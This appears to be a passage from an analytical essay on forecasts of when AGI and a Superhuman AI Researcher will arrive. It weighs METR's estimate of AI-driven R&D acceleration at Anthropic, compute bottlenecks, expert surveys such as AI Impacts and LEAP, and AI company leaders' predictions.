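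A high ECI score doesn't ensure usefulness at work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it sets for an employee. The six included the two models at the top of the index.

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. He converted ECI scores into METR horizons and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compared the same models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

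The larger ratios probably overstate the gap. In November, METR measured a 50% horizon of one working week, which suggests an 80% horizon of seven or eight hours, compared with the 26.7 hours that Naam extrapolated. That would lower the ratio with OpenAI's figure to about forty. Staff also give agents some tasks that nobody could complete as described, whereas people have finished most of METR's tasks. Even a fortyfold gap amounts to 5.3 doublings, so if the horizon for office work doubles every four months, as it does on the benchmark, office work trails by about 21 months.

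Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would imply. This evidence covers about four months at one company. If he is right, changing the threshold won't correct a forecast based on time horizons, because real work has a different doubling time from the benchmark. The uplift method would be less affected, because uplift is the speed-up in engineers' actual work.

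## When AI speeds up AI research

The forecasts that predict AGI soonest depend on a feedback loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. AI systems do some of the work of AI research, which produces better AI systems. Those systems do more of the work, and research speeds up. The AI Futures Project puts so much emphasis on the Superhuman AI Researcher because it expects the later milestones to follow quickly once a company can hand all its research to AI.

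Using AI to speed up AI research won't necessarily make progress accelerate, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose a company with a fixed staff and a fixed number of chips takes 12 months to make an improvement, and each equally large improvement after that takes 30% more work than the last. If each one also makes research 50% faster, the second takes 10.4 months and the third 9, and the intervals keep shrinking. Forecasters call this a software-only singularity, since it requires no extra hardware. If each improvement makes research only 20% faster, the second takes 13 months and the third 14, so progress slows down even though AI is doing more and more of the research.

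### Faster researchers and faster progress

AI can make researchers much faster while speeding up a company's progress only a little. Part of the progress comes from training models with more computing power, which faster researchers don't provide. The rest comes from better algorithms, and researchers need computing power to test those too.

For example, suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on some scale of capability, 6 from better algorithms and 4 from larger training runs. For progress to be 1.7 times as fast, the models must gain 17 points. If training runs still contribute 4, algorithms must contribute 13, which is 2.17 times as many as before. Economists often assume that output depends on the product of its inputs, each raised to some power (a Cobb–Douglas function). If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square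 root of labour. Researchers then have to work 2.17², or 4.7, times as fast:

overall speed-up = 0.4 + 0.6 × √(labour speed-up)

The right-hand column below gives labour half the weight of computing power, which replaces the square root with a cube root.

| Labour speed-up | Overall speed-up, equal weights | Overall speed-up, labour weighted half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 1.18x | 1.12x |
| 4.7x | 1.70x | 1.41x |
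| 7.1x | 2.00x | 1.55x |
| 12x | 2.48x | 1.77x |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the same way about a doubling of overall progress. She estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. She raises this to perhaps 10x because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, and the speed-up from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra compares a 10x speed-up to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would not be equivalent, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12x.

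The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* starts instead with how much AI speeds up individual workers. It estimates that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. The formula above gives 1.16 times for overall progress.

The amount of code written is an even less direct measure of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each produced eight times as much code a day as before AI, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that the eightfold rise implied a speed-up of more than 2x for individual researchers. A 2x labour speed-up would make overall progress only 1.25 times as fast.

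The choice of experiments also limits the pace of research, and the formula leaves it out. If AI writes the code while people still pick the experiments, a company may just run more experiments on mediocre ideas. An AI with good research taste would learn more from each experiment and need less computing power per discovery.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is the most detailed outside estimate of how much AI has sped up AI research at any one company. It draws on internal data that AI companies rarely show to outsiders. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on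 benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it may not apply to work that calls for judgement, which is also the main limitation of time horizons.

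The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x), though other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x. It offered two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the measured acceleration isn't real, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

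The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule out this reading. These models raised the estimate from about 1.7x, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9x.

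A doubling of the pace would not by itself show that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models can't easily explain METR's result, because the first came out in September 2024, so most of METR's baseline period already includes their effect. METR thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

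Lifland and colleagues concluded from these figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. A short calculation gives the same number. At 1.9x, progress is 0.9 above the old rate, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, which makes 1.72x. The result is sensitive to both inputs:

| Measured pace | Share due to AI | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | 80% | 1.7x |
| 1.9x | 50% | 1.45x |
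| 1.4x (all developers) | 80% | 1.3x |
| 1.3x (METR's low figure) | 80% | 1.2x |
| 3x (METR's high figure) | 80% | 2.6x |

Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the full report, the cuts included METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. According to Mowshowitz, they also included its analysis of bottlenecks. METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

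So the public has a fairly good measurement of the pace at one company and an expert guess about the cause. The guess deserves some weight because METR's staff had not expected to find this. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of time horizons and uplift appear above, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra reports that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and she thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already past its early-warning threshold.

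### The November 2026 forecasts

Five days after METR's report came out, Lifland and colleagues published forecasts with much earlier dates and cited the report as their main reason. They calculated that a 1.7x speed-up meant that real progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo's August forecast had been the earliest in the group, with a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Even in his version of the model, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November had been under 4%.

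The group now used several simple extrapolations as well as its full model.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the relationship between ECI and the speed-up of software research | July or December 2027 |
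| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The research-taste method is a simplified version of the full model that assumes progress stays at its recent pace. The date still moves a long way, because at twice the old pace a company makes two years' worth of the old progress in one. The July and September dates differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty about the model's inputs.

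The extrapolation of automation levels starts from Anthropic's graph of how much of its research AI was doing, from tasks that people still did themselves to tasks that AI did alone. Like the research-taste and labour-uplift methods, it leaves out any further acceleration from the feedback loop, which biases all three methods' dates late. Davidson's model assumes the loop from the start. If software alone can sustain the acceleration, the model predicts superintelligence in about a year, and a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to come earlier. That prediction doesn't help someone who doubts that software alone can sustain it.

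These dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent. At least four of the six use data about Anthropic, either METR's measurements or its own. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff overrate their AI, several of the dates are wrong in the same direction.

For the last method, the group ran its existing model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs in which AI sped up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. In half of these runs, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived by February 2027. This is earlier than the research-taste extrapolation predicts because AI in these runs has usually matched the median human researcher's taste by September 2026, and because the runs include further automation. The date became later when the group also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May. Under both conditions, the gain above 1x rises from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every three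 and a third months. The runs that met only the November condition had typically grown even faster.

The filter treats 1.7x as a known fact, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3x. A forecaster who trusted the old model should have combined the low probability it gave to such a large speed-up with the new evidence. Suppose she had initially given a speed-up of at least 1.7x a 4% chance. If she thought METR's report was five times as likely with a speed-up that large as with a smaller one, her new probability would be only 17%. If she thought the report was twenty times as likely, her new probability would be 45%.

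A better defence of the update is that the old model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered possible reasons, such as poorly chosen inputs, but reached no firm conclusion. If the model was wrong, though, its most extreme runs are a poor guide to what happens next, and the February date should count for little. The straight-line extrapolations are more persuasive because they require only that the recent pace continues.

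The authors' own forecasts, given above, were less extreme than the February median. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, they thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The second forecast depends much more on the feedback loop. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in September 2027, it has less than four months to produce the stronger AI before 2028.

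Cotra reached a similar conclusion by a different route. If the acceleration compounds, she wrote, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Mowshowitz, who also found METR's report credible, was more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and pointed out that small changes in an exponential's growth rate can shift the predicted dates a lot. A model that Kwa published in February 2026, with only eight inputs, predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. It simplified the AI Futures Model, so most of the difference between that date and the November dates comes from nine months of new data rather than from a different theory.

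### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The main evidence against a speed-up comes from Google DeepMind, which reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

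This doesn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, but it is a reason not to apply the 1.7x figure to AI progress in general. *My picture of the present in AI* had guessed that DeepMind was getting much less help from AI, because its models were worse at coding and research and its staff probably used them less. An industry where one company has doubled its pace and another has not changed would also fit METR's estimate of 1.4x for all developers. However, a forecast of when the first company will build a Superhuman AI Researcher only needs one company to be ahead.

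DeepMind's position may have changed within weeks. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The interview gave a general impression from an executive with new models to promote. The October report is better evidence for the period it covers because it rests on an index and a count of code changes, but it can't show what happened in November.

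OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity expresses the same thing as a number of options. A model with a perplexity of 3 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among three equally likely ones. Log-perplexity is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better.

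*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

A sudden bend like this could have a more ordinary explanation than the feedback loop taking hold. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, the company could then apply its backlog of ideas all at once, using computing power it already had, and the loss should stop falling so fast when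 the backlog runs out. If the next few models stay on the steeper line, the explanation will look much weaker.

Pachocki's expectations fit gw's account reasonably well. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), he thinks AI could help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. If he believed AI had already caused the 2026 bend, he would probably not place the burst in the future.

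The measurements may also be flawed. OpenAI tested its models on a small body of text from its own codebase. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports his concern but doubts that he is right. Another possible problem is that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which affects the score.

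Even a perfect record of loss would miss a large part of progress, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That difference amounts to about a year and a half of progress at 15 points a year, the rate that the AI Futures Project used in August. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has broken its trend while the capability indices have not, and that METR's hypothesis is that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs. Until someone settles the matter, the loss record is weak support for a date in 2027.

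### Computing power as the bottleneck

The main theoretical objection to the shortest forecasts is that research needs chips as well as researchers. However quickly an AI thinks of experiments, it still has to run them, and a company has to test promising ideas at scale because some that work in small models fail in large ones. The formula above already reduces the effect of extra labour for this reason. But in the formula, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of computing power, and there may be a limit to this. If algorithms could never improve more than three times as fast with today's chips, overall progress could not exceed 2.2x (0.4 + 0.6 × 3), no matter how many AI researchers the company had.

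Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the objection that if computing power limits AI research, and the time it takes to build factories limits how fast AI can add to the supply of chips, then the feedback loop will be slow and AI will improve over decades. The scenario's reply is that smarter researchers make better use of the chips they have. About half of AI's improvement since 2020 came from better algorithms, so algorithmic progress ten times as fast would make overall progress roughly five times as fast, even with no extra computing power. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that researchers can speed up algorithmic progress tenfold on the same chips, which sceptics deny.

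According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis, leaving only the pace so far public. If METR's figures are about right, any ceiling on the acceleration is above 1.7x, but it could be 2x or 20x.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reported that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had typically overestimated the computing power involved.

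This weakens one part of the objection. If 90% of progress comes from algorithms, instead of the 60% in the example above, researchers have to work only 3.2 times as fast, rather than 4.7 times, for overall progress to reach 1.7x. A company also doesn't have to wait for an enormous new data centre before it can train a better model. But Kaplan also described computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because a company can use modest amounts for the final training run and far more for the experiments leading up to it. A shortage of chips for experiments would still slow the loop, and Kaplan's figures give little indication of how severe that shortage is.

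### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It is using the delay to work on security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

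In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This small effect makes sense if most progress comes from algorithms, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving them during the delay and use the results in the January run, while other companies continue as before. Even if everything slipped by the full six weeks, a date of September 2027 would move only to late October or early November. The 14-day wait interrupts the feedback loop more directly because it keeps the newest model out of the research that produces the next one. It would delay each model by at most two weeks, which starts to matter only if a company develops many generations in a year.

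## What expert surveys and forecasting panels say

The forecasts described so far come from a few people who build models. Surveys and panels combine the answers of many people and usually give later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, puts the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power in the 2030s. It gives 2047 as AI researchers' estimate for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), based on a survey that was then two and a half years old.

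### From answers to a date

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run this survey four times. Each respondent gives three points, each pairing a number of years with a probability. Half of them are given the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and estimate how many years it will take for the milestone to become that likely. The other half are given periods, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimate the chance that the milestone arrives within each. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and average the curves. The survey's forecast is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

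The fitted curve is a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through any two points but usually misses the third, sometimes badly. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and found one respondent who had given a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski then used more flexible curves that pass through all three points. The combined result hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

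How the curves are combined matters much more. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 2%, 10% and 90% chance of arriving by 2040. The mean is 34% and the median is 10%. A minority who confidently expect HLMI soon raise the mean in the early years, and a minority of firm doubters lower it in later years, so the mean gives more weight to very early and very late dates than the median does.

| Answers combined | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
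|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI), mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median, flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

These are Adamczewski's figures, and his 2110 for occupations differs slightly from the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published. The year 2843 is so late because the forecasts are averaged. If a fifth of respondents give full automation almost no chance for centuries, the mean probability can't rise much above 80% during that time.

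Neither method is clearly right. Adamczewski uses the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. One weakness of the mean is that it barely changes with how sure a sceptic is. The mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and the mean of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, although the second sceptic thinks the event ten times less likely. The geometric mean of the odds would give 3.2% and 1.0%, but that method fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%, as many respondents did.

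Adamczewski pooled the two questions because they describe nearly the same event and because people who quote the survey tend to pick one. Of the 20 papers he looked at that cite the 2023 survey, seven gave a date, and six of those gave only the earlier one, for tasks. His pooled date of 2073 is harder to misuse, but it is a compromise between two answers that nobody has reconciled. The April review contains a small clue about why they differ. It describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, although the question told respondents to ignore adoption. If the reviewers misread the question, some respondents probably did too, and their dates would have been later.

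### Asking for a year or a probability

The 2047 date also averages answers to two forms of the question. Researchers asked to name a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, or about 2040. Those asked to name a probability put it 34 years away, or about 2057. Grace and colleagues assigned respondents at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. They don't know which form is more accurate and give them equal weight.

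This difference also appears in the raw answers, so the curve fitting did not create it. When researchers were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20. When they were asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years. The answers about retail salespeople differ even more. Respondents who were asked about 2073 typically gave a 90% chance that machines could do the job by then, but at most 15% of those asked to name the year for a 90% chance chose 2073 or later.

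One plausible explanation is that people without a firm view take their cue from the numbers in the question. When asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years, they tend to give figures that rise gradually. Asking for the year of near-certainty makes them name a date, and few will choose one in the 22nd century. Whatever the cause, a gap of ten or fifteen years between two surveys may reflect only a difference in how the questions were asked.

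### Four surveys of AI researchers

The survey's questions have stayed almost identical since 2016, so its dates can at least be compared with one another. In 2016, 352 researchers gave a combined date of 2061 for HLMI. In 2022, 738 researchers gave 2060, which *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) first reported as 2059. By that first figure, the expected wait had shrunk from 45 years to 37, mostly because six years had passed. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2,778 researchers gave 2047.

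The 13-year shift in 2023 was probably a real change of opinion. AI Impacts had expanded its invitations from researchers published at two venues to those published at six, but this made no notable difference to the answers. Even the more cautious half of respondents, who gave probabilities, expected a shorter wait in 2023 (34 years) than the whole sample had in 2022.

Researchers' views on specific tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 questions about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The expected dates moved one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. Most of the milestones were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move, but the expected wait for HLMI had fallen by about a third. Researchers seem to have revised their general sense of how close human-level AI was without expecting most of the specific steps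 much sooner.

A fourth survey, in 2024, had 1,580 respondents. In October 2025, Grace still described the results as coming soon. The title of AI Impacts' eventual summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, continues with "sooner than we thought", so the forecast dates appear to have moved earlier again. But these respondents, too, answered before any of the models that METR measured in 2025 and 2026 were released.

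### Who answers, and how far they agree

AI Impacts contacted roughly 20,000 researchers for its 2023 survey, and about 15% took it. When *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the results, a reader objected that people who do not worry about AI may have ignored the invitation and would have answered differently.

AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that a 15% response rate is respectable for such a long mailing list, and that a similar survey by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because they objected to the questions.

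Most of this defence concerns the survey's questions about human extinction, where the worry about bias is greatest. For dates, the best available check compares researchers by where they studied. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and they were 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond. If half of the people invited had studied in Asia, correcting for their lower response rate would move the average date earlier by less than a year. The other main difference AI Impacts found was that women were only about two-thirds as likely as average to respond. Women made up about a tenth of the researchers, so this is unlikely to have moved the dates much.

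The respondents also disagreed far more than a single date suggests. In Adamczewski's analysis, which pools tasks and occupations, a quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Some of that spread comes from differences in how the question was asked. Still, researchers seem unaware of how divided they are. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

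A large sample gives a very precise estimate of the average opinion, but it doesn't reduce the disagreement among experts. The narrow band around the curve in AI Impacts' published graph shows only the uncertainty in that average, and most individual forecasts lie well outside it.

### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in mid-2025 and sends out a new wave of questions about every month. Its experts are AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. Many of the same people answer multiple waves, so the Forecasting Research Institute can tell whether an average moved because people changed their minds or because different people responded. In the first wave and the eighth, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture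 a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are modest given that METR's time horizons roughly quadrupled over the same nine months.

The AGI forecast discussed above also came from the eighth wave. Experts gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and estimated when it would arrive if it did. Multiplying the 80% by the probabilities in those conditional estimates gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by about 2057, and 60% by 2065. For superforecasters, whose conditional median date was 2047, the same calculation gives a 40% chance by that year.

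Multiplying medians is reliable only if the experts who think AGI least likely also expect it latest. Suppose one expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 20% chance of arriving by 2050. A second gives 50% and 50%, and a third gives 95% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 16%, 25% and about 86%, with a median of 25%. Most panelists are probably more consistent than this, since those who doubt that AGI will come also tend to expect it later.

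### Forecasting other panelists' answers

LEAP often asks its panelists to predict what the panel will conclude. This lets the institute reward accurate answers on matters that have no agreed test, but it makes the results easy to misreport. One question in the first wave described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would then choose each description as the best match. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid", which the institute misreported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

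The 23% is a predicted share of the vote, not a probability, and it is compatible with anything from a zero to a 46% chance that at least half of the panel picks "rapid". An expert who is certain that 23% of her colleagues will choose "rapid" sees no chance of that. Another might think there is a 46% chance that half of the panel will choose it and that otherwise nobody will, which also gives an expected share of 23%.

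Critics pointed this out, including titotal, who had also criticised the model behind *AI 2027*. The institute then corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to describe the 23% as the share of panelists expected to choose the rapid scenario.

Critics also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious, leaving no option for panelists who expected less. In that scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the report's authors replied, correctly, that the slow scenario would still be the "best match" for any slower outcome. Even so, calling that much progress "slow" may have nudged people towards expecting more. The same author noted that some panelists had said the slow scenario had already happened, so the panel evidently disagreed about what AI could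 already do as well as about its future.

The AGI forecast doesn't have the first fault, because panelists gave an actual probability that more than half of the panel would agree. Panelists who expect their colleagues to be slow to agree will still give later dates, but that could explain a difference of a few years, hardly one of decades.

### Why the dates are later than the model builders'

In the same spring, Kokotajlo predicted that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks around 2029, and Lifland predicted around 2033. Differences in what is being forecast explain little of the gap between these dates and 2050, as the comparison of definitions above showed.

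The AI Impacts date of 2047 comes from a 2023 survey, and the survey's age explains part of the gap. Age can't explain the gap for LEAP, whose experts answered two and a half years later, after enormous progress, and still gave a later date, even though their target leaves out physical work. They also had to name a year, a question format that produced the earlier date, 2040, in the AI Impacts survey. The two groups contain different people, so this doesn't show that anyone has become more sceptical, but it does suggest that a new survey of experts wouldn't necessarily match the models' dates.

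Answers to LEAP's questions about METR's time horizons show the disagreement more directly. When the spring wave opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, METR's original rate. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert's date for eight hours was 2030. Either the experts expected the trend to slow sharply right after 2026, or they followed it for the near question and relied on general caution for the distant one. Before the wave closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the 3.4 hours forecast for the end of the year.

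The superforecasters, by contrast, expected a time horizon of 3.5 hours by the end of the year and eight hours in 2028, which is close to a steady trend. But their date for AGI was only three years earlier than the experts'. They seem to have accepted most of METR's trend while doubting that it leads quickly to a system that can do nearly everything in every office job. That doubt is reasonable, and better benchmark results alone won't settle it, because nobody knows what time horizon would be enough for even an Automated Coder, as the AI Futures Project admits.

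Dates on Metaculus, where anyone can post a forecast and revise it at any time, fall between those of the two camps. Between February and October 2025, the median date moved three and a half years later, from April 2030 to October 2033, while the model builders' dates were also moving later. Metaculus's target differs too much from LEAP's for a close comparison, but the move shows that crowds sometimes revise towards later dates.

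The last difference is in who does the forecasting. The AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes, and only about 10% of respondents in 2023 said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack skill in forecasting. The model builders have spent years on the question, but people rarely spend years forecasting AGI unless they already suspect it is near. Short-range results don't yet favour either camp. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later.

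## Arguments for near-certainty, early and late

Some people are much surer than the typical survey respondent. In August 2026 Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level. Ten months earlier, an essay had put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%, so at least one of the two forecasts is badly wrong.

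### What company leaders say

The heads of three leading AI companies became more confident in the winter of 2024–25. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that month that he was more confident than ever that powerful capabilities would arrive within two or three years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in the autumn that AGI could be as little as ten years away, but by January his estimate was three to five years.

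In April 2026, Hassabis saw a very good chance of AGI within five years, and in June he expected it in three to five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). By October he was saying two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon'*. A shorter window doesn't necessarily mean an earlier date, because each window starts when the forecast is made. The table therefore converts such forecasts into calendar dates. Musk's two forecasts come from *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry.

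| Forecast | Time given | Calendar date |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January 2025 | Three to five years | Early 2028 to early 2030 |
| Hassabis, June 2026 | Three to five years | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Amodei, August 2023 | Two or three years | 2025 to 2026 |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Two or three years | 2027 to early 2028 |
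| Musk, April 2024 | Around the end of next year | End of 2025 |
| Musk, August 2026 | By the end of next year | End of 2027 |

The middle of Hassabis's range was early 2029 in January 2025 and spring 2029 in October 2026, though it had moved later in between. Musk's date slipped by two years in 28 months. Amodei's slipped by almost a month for each month that passed, but his two forecasts had different targets. In 2023 he meant an AI that would seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and in 2025 he meant something much more capable. Hassabis's forecasts are not claims of near-certainty, but Amodei made such a claim early in 2025. He expected "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030".

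Hassabis also sets a high bar for AGI, requiring all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In February he proposed what he calls the Einstein test, in which developers would give an AI only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and see whether it could work out, unprompted, what Einstein published in 1905 (程, 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*). An AI could meet LEAP's definition, which concerns ordinary professional work, and still fail this test.

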